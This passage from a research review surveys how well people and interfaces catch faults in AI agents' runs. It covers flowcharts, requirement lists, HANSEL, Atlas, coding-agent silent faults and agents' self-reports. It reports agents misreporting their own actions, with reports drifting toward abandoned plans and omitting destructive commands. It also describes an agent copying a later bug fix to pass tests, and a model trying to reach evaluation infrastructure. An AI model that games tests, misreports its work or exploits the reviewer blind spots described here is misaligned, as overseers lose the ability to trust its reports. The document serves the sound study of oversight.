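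In the opening study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: add a pizza to an online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, or try again. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task, and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

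The agent's most common fault in the ticket task was estimating the youth price when it could not find it, which happened in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one after Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

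Some participants accepted a result despite a problem they had seen or could have seen. One believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed only two. Another noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it. A better highlight might have helped the first participant, but the second had already noticed the problem.

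The error rates do not show how often people overlook faults, because a result could also be wrong if someone noticed a problem but failed to get it fixed. The best figure for noticing, three out of six, comes from a sample far too small to estimate a rate. The study is more useful for its examples. The faults people missed were often small assumptions, made in the middle of a run, that did not stop the agent from finishing.

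Participants also found the log repetitive. Several focused on the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. Such a reader would have no reason to open the log if the answer contained a plausible estimate of a ticket price.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirement lists

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three ways to summarise a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For example, a requirement for a Friday train ticket would be that the search was limited to Fridays, and an assumption for a museum membership might be that the family would not bring guests.

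Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right answer, and participants could always read the full log.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
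| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The requirement list did best, but each design used different tasks. If the two wrong answers shown with flowcharts were harder to catch, that alone would make flowcharts look worse. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so the best and worst designs differ by only six judgements.

People using the requirement list also took longer and went back to the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. They may have caught more errors because they read more of the log. If so, a more polished list that answered all their questions might lose that benefit, because they would have less reason to go back to the log.

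### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can choose sensible steps and carry one out badly. In a flowchart, a box labelled "check the reviews" looks the same whether the agent read every review or only the first. A reader who asks whether they would have taken the same steps will answer yes and may not check how well the agent carried them out.

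Looking at the agent's process helps when a step is missing. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had skipped a required step, checking whether a reviewer had a child. Another accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the kind of information they would have relied on themselves. Some participants left screenshots unopened when several supported the same claim.

The date-library run from the first section would also look reasonable in a flowchart, which might show that the agent read the file's history but not that it copied a later fix.

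A requirement list would also miss this if its only entry were "all tests pass". Adding "the agent used no code written after the bug report" would help, but someone would have to think of that beforehand. Listing the agent's assumptions is more promising for finding silent faults because it can reveal choices nobody anticipated. For example, the entry "assumed that later commits were allowed" would direct a reviewer to the problem. Participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors.

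The faults in these studies were wrong answers, which people could check against the web, whereas in the date-library run only the process is at fault. The studies therefore don't show that safety evaluators should hide the process. Several participants also struggled to interpret requirements and citations without the order of events.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

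For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirement list to the Magentic-UI log and linked each requirement and assumption to highlighted passages and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant something contradicted it. The comparison interface showed the ordinary log and screenshots.

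Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, and two of the four were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and the tasks paired with them. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
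| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that effects on time and confidence can be compared. For two separate groups of judgements, it is

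g = J × (new average − old average) / s, where J ≈ 1 − 3/(4 × df − 1)

Here s is the pooled standard deviation and df is the total number of judgements minus two. J corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate effects. When correctly rejecting a wrong answer, people were 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and s was about 62 seconds, which gives −0.67 before the correction. With 26 judgements, J is 0.97, so g is −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For the overall comparisons in the first two rows, the researchers used a version of the formula for paired data.

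A large g can still be very uncertain. The 95% interval for confidence in wrongly accepted answers runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which allows for moderate harm as well as a large benefit. For the time taken to reject a wrong answer, a rough calculation gives an interval of −1.4 to 0.1, which includes no saving. The separate calculations for wrong and right answers also treat every judgement as independent, although the same person often made two, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

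The rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48 (37 instead of 35). The published averages imply that both came from right answers, of which people wrongly rejected two with the ordinary log and none with the new interface. People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new interface made no difference to the number of errors they caught.

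Confidence ratings were less informative with the new interface. With the ordinary log, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the new interface, the two averages were almost the same (4.71 and 4.82). Sending every low-confidence verdict to a second reviewer would therefore catch many mistaken acceptances with the ordinary log, but with the new interface it would be little better than choosing verdicts at random. These averages come from groups of 11 to 24 judgements, so they need replication.

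Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the problem. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, following the agent's own account. If a requirement was wrongly recorded in the log as met, the list showed a green tick, so part of the agent's self-report looked like an independent check. One participant pointed out that a tick implies complete certainty.

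The researchers made the annotations by hand, so it is also hard to predict how an automated version would perform. A language model might highlight passages less relevant than the ones the researchers chose. But software that compared each requirement with the tool outputs could show a red cross where the agent's account was wrong. The study did not test such a check, which might improve detection more than better links and highlights would.

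Participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces. They also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A transcript reviewer usually cannot repeat an agent's run as easily as a web search, so the display could help or hurt more in transcript review.

### Showing only the pages behind an answer

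Another way to shorten a run is to remove the steps that did not contribute to the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled 96 runs by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps were needed to trace how the agent reached its answer. The rest included loading home pages, scrolling and failed searches.

Their tool, also called HANSEL, uses a language model to select the relevant pages. It then opens each one as a working web page, with the agent's searches and filters in place and the evidence highlighted. HANSEL found 86% of the pages the researchers had labeled relevant, and 80% of the pages it selected had that label.

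Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL on 14 people recruited through a university. Each person checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to submit the correct answer for each. They used HANSEL for four tasks and, for the other four, a chat window with links to the pages the agent had visited. The step-by-step log was available in both.

People who submitted the correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Overall accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the correct one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without.

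Their opinions of the two interfaces differed far more. On a five-point scale, they rated HANSEL at 4.00 for helping them identify problems and the chat window at 2.57. Their average confidence in their answers rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some of this increase may have been justified, since the published averages do not separate right answers from wrong ones. But someone relying on these ratings would expect a much larger improvement in detection than two cases out of 28.

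Session recordings show that HANSEL saved time by letting people finish more checks without leaving the tool. They finished half of their successful checks this way, compared with 5% in the chat window, where people often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. But this also meant that fewer people checked the answer independently. Some mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and did not examine whether those actions were correct.

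HANSEL's rule for choosing evidence would need to change for safety reviews. Its language model is prompted to drop abandoned plans, failed attempts and blocked pages. This makes sense for checking an apartment search, but a blocked attempt to do something forbidden may be the most important part of a safety transcript. In the AISI case from the first section, HANSEL might have dropped the model's attempt to reach the evaluation infrastructure because it contributed nothing to an answer.

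The same rule could help with the date-library run. The copied commit contributed to the result, so a good extraction would keep it and show it close to the final edit. An empty list of evidence can also be informative. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, the agent named a bar near a museum from general knowledge rather than from a web page. HANSEL would make this obvious by showing no evidence pages.

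### A tree of the paths an agent did not take

The Atlas tool, by Suh and colleagues, keeps the abandoned paths that HANSEL removes. They based it on interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who used agents for work lasting from minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 struggled to reconstruct what an agent had decided and why.

Several interviewees described silent faults, though interviews can only reveal faults that somebody eventually found. One had confirmed that an agent followed the plan, but later discovered an implementation error that affected the result. Another found by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. A third said a single incorrect `if` statement had invalidated a whole experiment, and they caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

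Suh and colleagues also asked the 14 researchers in their later trial how they usually review agents' work. Thirteen skimmed the outputs and prioritised those that seemed important, and 12 asked the agent follow-up questions. Seven compared the results with the original goal, and only two read the outputs from beginning to end. Most therefore relied on cues about importance or on the agent's own explanations, which are unlikely to expose a fault that looks routine.

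Atlas displays a run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one of the agent's turns, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. In the trial, each researcher reviewed two runs on questions from their own work, one in Atlas and one in a chat window with a document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. The researchers had about 20 minutes to review each run.

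In both conditions, participants had access to the full log, including the deferred and ruled-out directions. They gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 out of 7 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the chat window. They rated their workload at 8.8 on a 20-point scale with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat window. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. This is good evidence that people can find available information unclear, and that a different layout can make it clearer.

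Suh and colleagues collected only ratings and comments, so they did not test whether participants' understanding was correct. They acknowledge that these data do not establish better verification. Someone who misread the tree but felt sure of their reading would have given Atlas a high score. One of the three questions behind the clarity rating asked whether people could tell which directions the agent had considered but not pursued. The tree was built to display those directions, so a higher rating partly confirms that people saw its branches.

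The two conditions also used different runs, which averaged 190 items in the chat window and 151 in Atlas. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it may have made the chat window feel more demanding.

A more serious limitation for safety reviews is that Atlas's tree shows only the decisions that the agent reported. The instructions for several phases of a run told the agent to record two or three deferred paths, and Atlas built the tree from such records. A choice to limit a sample to 20 would appear only if the agent had described it as a decision, and an agent that copied a bug fix might record only "inspected the file's history". A tree built from commands and outputs would depend less on the agent's account, though software would still have to work out which actions mattered.

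Six of the participants then used Atlas for about a week. One had concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset. Unlike the trial's ratings, this case shows a user catching an actual error, but one case does not establish how often summaries leave out such failures or how often a reader of the tree would notice them.

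### Larger gains when people know what to look for

Other trials have found clearer improvements in accuracy. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared an interactive diagram called VibeTrace with the ordinary log of a coding agent. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions. They got 95% right with the diagram, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the log, taking about 100 seconds.

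In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to look up facts about two long runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Accuracy was 93% with their interface and 80% with an existing dashboard, and the average time per question was 90 seconds, compared with 145 for the dashboard. One low score of 50% accounted for part of the difference in accuracy. The researchers told people where to find the relevant information because they wanted to measure comprehension rather than familiarity with the software.

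In both trials, the questions directed participants' attention. Participants asked "What caused this failure?" knew there had been a failure, and those asked "Which files did the agent create?" knew what to look for. Reviewers with a specific question may benefit from these displays as much as the participants did, but the trials provide much weaker evidence about whether reviewers would notice a suspicious commit without being asked about it.

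The largest trial came closer to measuring detection, but it used school mathematics instead of agents' runs. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 125 people to one of four displays. Each person judged ten solutions written by a language model and had to identify the faulty step in any that were wrong.

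| Display of the solution | Error detection rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Step-by-step pseudocode | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

This is the best evidence that layout can affect how many errors people find, because the underlying solutions were the same. Highlighted text had more than half of the graph's advantage over plain text, so much of the benefit may come from dividing the text into steps and keeping the problem in view.

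The mathematics graph did best here, while the flowchart did worst in the Magentic-UI comparison, likely in part because their boxes contained different information. The graph showed the quantities and the operations connecting them, so a reader could see a wrong calculation in the graph itself. The flowchart named the agent's actions, so a reader had to open screenshots to see how the agent had carried them out.

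The mathematics trial is still very different from transcript review. Its solutions had four to seven steps, and 450 of the 500 in the pool were wrong, whereas a safety evaluator may read hundreds of messages in a collection where 1% of runs are faulty. The experiments on rare targets showed that people report errors more readily when they expect them.

The evidence in *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) consists only of opinions. Experts found a graph of a scientific agent's work easier to understand and interpret. Such ratings can help designers judge whether a display is usable, but they don't measure how many errors people caught. HANSEL's users rated it much better at revealing problems even though they corrected only two more wrong answers.

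### What a dozen participants can establish

The table compares how many wrong answers people caught in the trials where they had to check complete runs. The intervals are rough and treat each judgement as independent.

| Comparison | Wrong answers caught | Difference | 95% interval, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart and requirement list, with different tasks | 9 of 23 and 15 of 23 | +26 | −2 to 54 |
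| Ordinary log and log with linked requirements | 13 of 24 and 13 of 24 | 0 | −28 to 28 |
| Source links and HANSEL | 17 of 28 and 19 of 28 | +7 | −18 to 32 |

No study has shown that any display of a complete run helps people catch more errors. The requirement list looked promising in the uneven comparison, but there was no improvement in the balanced trial. HANSEL's extracted pages clearly saved time, and the linked requirements probably did too. Confidence rose in both trials, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed the ticks, highlights, links and assumptions together, so nobody can tell which change caused the false confidence.

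Display may still affect detection despite these results. With 24 judgements per design, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the share of errors caught rose from 54% to about 88%. To detect a rise from 54% to 64% with the same reliability, researchers would need about 375 judgements of faulty runs per design, or about 94 reviewers each judging four faulty runs per design.

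Trials with 12 people are better suited to finding how a display misleads its users, for example by leading them to take a sensible plan as proof of a correct result. Evaluators could collect the larger samples over time by planting known faults in routine reviews and randomly varying the display. They should record reviewers' confidence separately for faults they catch and faults they miss, because an overall average cannot reveal false confidence. They should also avoid telling reviewers which transcripts contain planted faults or what kind to expect, since every trial described here asked people to check an answer or gave them a question about the run.

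## How reviewers behave when nothing warns them of a fault

The people in most of those trials knew they were looking for errors. A programmer who hands a job to an agent usually has no such hint, and often the agent's tests have already passed. Researchers have studied how programmers check an agent's work in this situation through one controlled experiment and several sets of interviews and observations. None of these studies recruited safety evaluators, and the participants mostly inspected finished code instead of a full transcript. The evidence is therefore most relevant to the last steps of a review, when someone decides whether a plausible result needs a closer look.

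### Faults that passed the automatic checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, such as one to add up members' charges and refunds. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before they could hand in the function, it had to pass hidden automatic checks. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

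Each participant received correct code in two tasks. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers varied the order between participants.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. If an evaluator had sent every verdict rated 3 or lower to a second reader, that reader would have seen only 9 of the 43 missed faults.

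| Task | Silent fault | Fixed | Average confidence | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
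| Attendance | Drops members who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Conflicts | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |

The share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across the six faults, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose and is not an estimate of how many silent faults people catch in general. The Conflicts fault was a `<=` where the code needed `<`, and it showed only if one class ended at the exact minute the next began.

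### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases, using their messages to the agent, the code they ran and their edits.

| Stage reached | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent fault present | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
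| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. Almost everyone did some extra checking, but in 23 cases it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. On the billing task, rerunning the example might not have exposed a fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

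The largest loss by far came from extra checking that was not relevant to the fault. If everyone who did extra checking had made it relevant, and had then done as well as the people who managed this unaided, they would have fixed about 42 faults through extra checking instead of 26. If everyone who produced evidence of a fault had understood it, the number would have risen only to about 30. For a transcript viewer, this favours showing the task's requirements beside the run, and marking those that no test covers, over making reviewers check more in general.

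In the five cases where people had the evidence and missed its meaning, they had run code whose output was wrong and read it as right. A reviewer in the date-library example could likewise read both dates and not see that one had to come before the other.

Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They did extra checking equally often in both sets of tasks, but they recognised the fault in 31% of the earlier cases and 54% of the later ones. One participant, surprised by a failure, concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since there was no group without feedback to compare with. Even so, average confidence on the silent faults barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

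### Signals that failed to predict success

Most of the measures Dissanayake and colleagues recorded were of little use for spotting careless reviews. Typing speed, cursor distance, and the heart and breathing measures did not distinguish fixed faults from missed ones. Across all the cases, people's eyes rested on fewer points per minute when they fixed the fault, but for the 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other, the number was higher when they fixed the fault.

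Time spent on a task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of that gap must be time spent repairing the code after finding the fault. Time also predicted success poorly across tasks. Participants spent longer on Conflicts, which only one of them fixed, than on Billing, which nine fixed. Requiring reviewers to keep each transcript open for ten minutes would therefore give little assurance that they find its faults.

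People who fixed the fault also spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A viewer that measured diligence by counting clicks would wrongly score the people who fixed the fault as less diligent.

Self-rated thoroughness was a somewhat better indicator than confidence of whether someone had fixed the fault. On a five-point scale, the same 16 people rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the fault than on the one where they didn't. A rating was useful only when compared with that person's usual rating, because some people gave higher ratings than others. Participants also rated themselves after the task, so finding the fault may have made them feel more thorough.

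### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task on which the checks had failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This may be because a visible failure makes people suspicious and a single success makes them relax again.

This evidence is weak because only six people contributed to the second figure, and two more fixes would have raised it from 9% to 27%. The tasks in the two groups also differed in difficulty, although the gap in fix rates remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants who encountered the silent fault before the visible failure in each round fixed 39% of the silent faults, about the same as those who encountered it afterwards. That comparison is also hard to interpret, because everyone had seen a visible failure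 by the start of the second round.

If the effect is real, the order of a review queue matters. A reviewer who has just seen a crash or a blatant violation might read the next transcript well but the one after that badly. Planted faults would have to appear often to keep reviewers alert, which fits the earlier finding that rare targets are easier to miss.

### Meeting a problematic action and correcting it

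A person who supervises an agent while it works can prevent faults as well as correct them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between the two. In the study, 48 participants used agents that operate websites and programs through the screen, as a person would. The researchers compared four oversight strategies on the live web, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved.

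The choice of strategy affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they corrected those actions once they were visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants' success at intervening did not improve as much. No strategy received the best participant ratings on every measure.

Suppose an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 runs without a plan and in 20 of 100 with one, and its user corrects 30% of these actions in both cases. The number left uncorrected falls from 28 to 14, even though the user is no better at spotting them. In a study that measured only the final harm, the plan would appear to have improved oversight.

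A transcript reviewer reads a run after it has ended and cannot prevent anything, so the advantage of planning does not carry over. Chen and colleagues also found, from what participants told them, that keeping the power to intervene was not enough, because intervention depended on whether people could tell that a risky moment called for their judgement. This less encouraging finding does apply to transcript reviewers. At step 4 of the date-library run, the reviewer has every control they need but no sign that this is the moment to use them.

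### How developers describe their own checking

Interviews help explain why so much checking is generic. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Most of them never actively followed the agent's reasoning while it worked. When they reviewed its work afterwards, they relied on four shortcuts:

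- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over outputs, explanations and change summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know.

One developer compared each piece of the agent's work with the reasoning before it and was satisfied when the two matched. They match in the date-library run, where the agent says it will look at the file's history and then does. Another developer had released a feature written in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and "they looked legit". Reading every line does not protect a reviewer who can't tell what wrong code would look like.

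Participants did not always take these shortcuts. One approved every line because colleagues would ask him how the code worked, and others checked new features in old, tangled programs more strictly than prototypes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview study, similarly found that practitioners adjusted their scrutiny to risk, complexity and time pressure, and supervised the agent less as they became more confident in it.

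In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets, and then surveyed them. All four worked hard to understand the task, and three read the agent's plan carefully. Once the agent began producing code, two looked away from the laptop. Another made the remark that gave the paper its title. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. Only one participant looked further into the process, and did so because the output was wrong.

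*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts that found a similar shift. The analysts first checked what the tool had done, and asked whether the result made sense only if something looked wrong. When a fault gives no visible sign, nothing prompts them to ask whether the result makes sense.

Interviews and observations like these can show which shortcuts people use and why the shortcuts seem reasonable to them, but not how often each one lets a fault through. This is because people can't describe faults they never discovered, and developers may misreport their own checking, as the pilots in the simulated flights did. Twelve of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants worked at the researchers' own company, and most gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to check than a long run. The recall questions in the spreadsheet study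 provide firmer evidence because the researchers compared the answers with the actual files, but that evidence comes from only four people.

A larger survey suggests these habits are common. Of the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 73% said they ran the code and checked its output. About 99% had at some time accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

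### What a passing score does to scrutiny

Transcript viewers often show a run's score next to its messages. In *Looks Fine to Me*, one participant ran the test cases and the required checks, "and when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", although he had been told that the checks were incomplete. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018), an analysis of GitHub activity, likewise suggests that reviewers may have more confidence in code that has passed automated builds and tests, though activity records can't confirm what reviewers were thinking.

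The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues does not isolate the effect of a pass, because the visible faults were also cruder, such as returning nothing at all, and the failed check came with a comment that explained the problem. To isolate it, researchers would have to show people the same faulty run with a pass, with no score, and with a score that appeared only after their verdict. Nobody has done this with transcripts.

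People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person deciding could not have known the outcome. This is called outcome bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated a classic test in which people rate a physician's decision to operate, from −3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one). The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. Similarly, a reviewer who sees "Pass" may judge the agent's `git show` command more favorably.

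Language models that judge runs are also sensitive to the outcome. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) found that access to the outcome substantially changed how well a model judge told runs apart, while hiding the raw tool outputs or revealing the reference solution made little difference. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judge queried a database and found clear evidence that an agent had completed its task, but it had also been given an expert's false statement that the agent had failed, and it deferred to the expert. A scanner that reads the score together with the transcript may therefore partly repeat the score when it decides whether to raise a flag.

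Reviewers could avoid relying on a passing result if they could judge how good the tests were, but this is hard too. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with machine-written assertions, which are statements that a program's result must satisfy. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made people more confident.

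A pass should make a reviewer more suspicious of some faults. Suppose agents copy a later fix in 10 of 1,000 runs and pass every time, while 60% of the other 990 runs pass without copying. Copying then accounts for 10 of the 604 passing runs, or 1.7%, and none of the failures. The same is true of cruder shortcuts. *ClawTrack* (2026) describes a "lucky pass" in which an agent earned a perfect task score after a long detour through irrelevant searches.

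As with flags, hiding the score until the reviewer has saved a verdict would remove the reassurance. Software could use the hidden score to choose which runs to show, so reviewers could still concentrate on successes. A smaller change would be to replace "Pass" with a description of what passed, such as "42 date tests passed; no test of where the code came from". Dissanayake and colleagues suggest something similar for coding tools but have not tested it.

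### Whether professional evaluators would do better

Safety evaluators look for faults as part of their job, so they might be less easily reassured. *Looks Fine to Me* supports this. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, the intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Participants also did better in the second round, once they knew that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Several participants checked less because the tasks felt unimportant, and an evaluator is less likely to feel that way about a model awaiting release.

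However, experience with AI agents, unlike experience with Python, was unrelated to success, so familiarity with transcripts may not help by itself. Even the advanced programmers missed about four in ten silent faults, although the functions were short and they had the requirements at hand. One task in three contained a silent fault, whereas for an evaluator the rate may be one in a hundred. Evaluators' habits may not be very different either, since only two of the 14 researchers surveyed for Atlas read an agent's outputs from beginning to end.

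Professional evaluators would probably catch more of these faults than the 36 programmers did, mainly because they would know that a pass proves little. This is an inference from small groups of programmers, not a finding about evaluators. It is weakest for faults that depend on knowing the rules of a specific task. An evaluator who has never worked on the date library may be in the same position as the developer who read every line of Go.

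## How much of a run its summary preserves

Even a careful reviewer cannot detect a fault from a summary that omits it. Several research teams have compared summaries with the full records behind them, using language models or labeling by hand. They did not test reviewers, so their results show only what the summaries contain and not what people notice. Most of these studies cover coding agents, often working for ordinary developers rather than in safety evaluations.

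A transcript viewer may display three kinds of summary: the agent's report on its own run, a summary of the transcript written afterwards by a separate model, and a shortened version of the model's reasoning, which some developers supply in place of the full text.

### Three measures of a self-report

In the largest study, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. For each session they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its final message, which they treated as the self-report. They sorted the steps in all three into six types, such as reading, writing and executing commands.

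Suppose an agent plans to read a configuration file, edit the login code and run the tests. Of its ten tool calls, eight read files, two edit the login code and none runs a test. In its self-report, the agent says it checked the configuration, fixed the login code and ran the tests.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim / all actions)

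Each claim can match only one action. Here two claims match an action and the third matches none, so omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

Recoverability is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. A language model reads the report and lists the types of action it implies. The score, called F1, combines the precision and recall of that list:

F1 = 2 × correct items / (items listed + actions in the log)

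The model would list a read, an edit and a command. Two of these are correct, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 10) = 0.31.

The repair index compares the report's resemblance to the plan with its resemblance to the log. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of action types that appears in both records in the same order, even with other actions in between:

repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report

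All three steps in the report appear in the plan, but only two appear in the log. The index is therefore 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33, and a positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. If the agent had run the tests at the end, the index would have been zero.

### Why 9.4% is mostly a matter of length

On average, self-reports referred to 9.4% of the actions in their sessions, and the model rebuilt the log with an F1 of 0.20. These scores are low mostly because reports make few claims and each claim counts as one action at most, even one such as "I updated all 12 files". The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, which can match at most 6.8% of the actions. A reader who inferred four actions and got them all right would have an F1 of 0.13, close to the median score of 0.14.

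Counting only the final message also lowers the figure, because an action described only in an earlier message counts as omitted. The sessions averaged about seven agent messages each. An evaluation run with one task and one closing report might therefore score better.

A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, so a low percentage is not a defect by itself. A report can omit 30 routine file reads with little loss to the reader, but omitting the deletion of a directory may hide the most important event in the run. The SWE-chat log included 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, and the share of those that reports mention would be more useful to a safety evaluator than the overall average. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) uses a count of this kind, which includes runs where the agent executes a destructive command and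 never mentions it.

Reviewers also cannot pick out troubled runs by looking for reports that omit a lot, because omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Reports that resemble the plan

The median repair index was exactly zero across the 2,327 sessions for which it was available, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as execution departed from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report drifts back towards that plan. This would be a serious problem for reviewers who check a report against the plan, because the two would agree even when the agent had done something else.

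However, part of the pattern follows from the definitions. The index can be positive only when execution departs from the plan, because if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any sequence the report shares with the plan must also be in the log. Some rise would therefore probably appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports.

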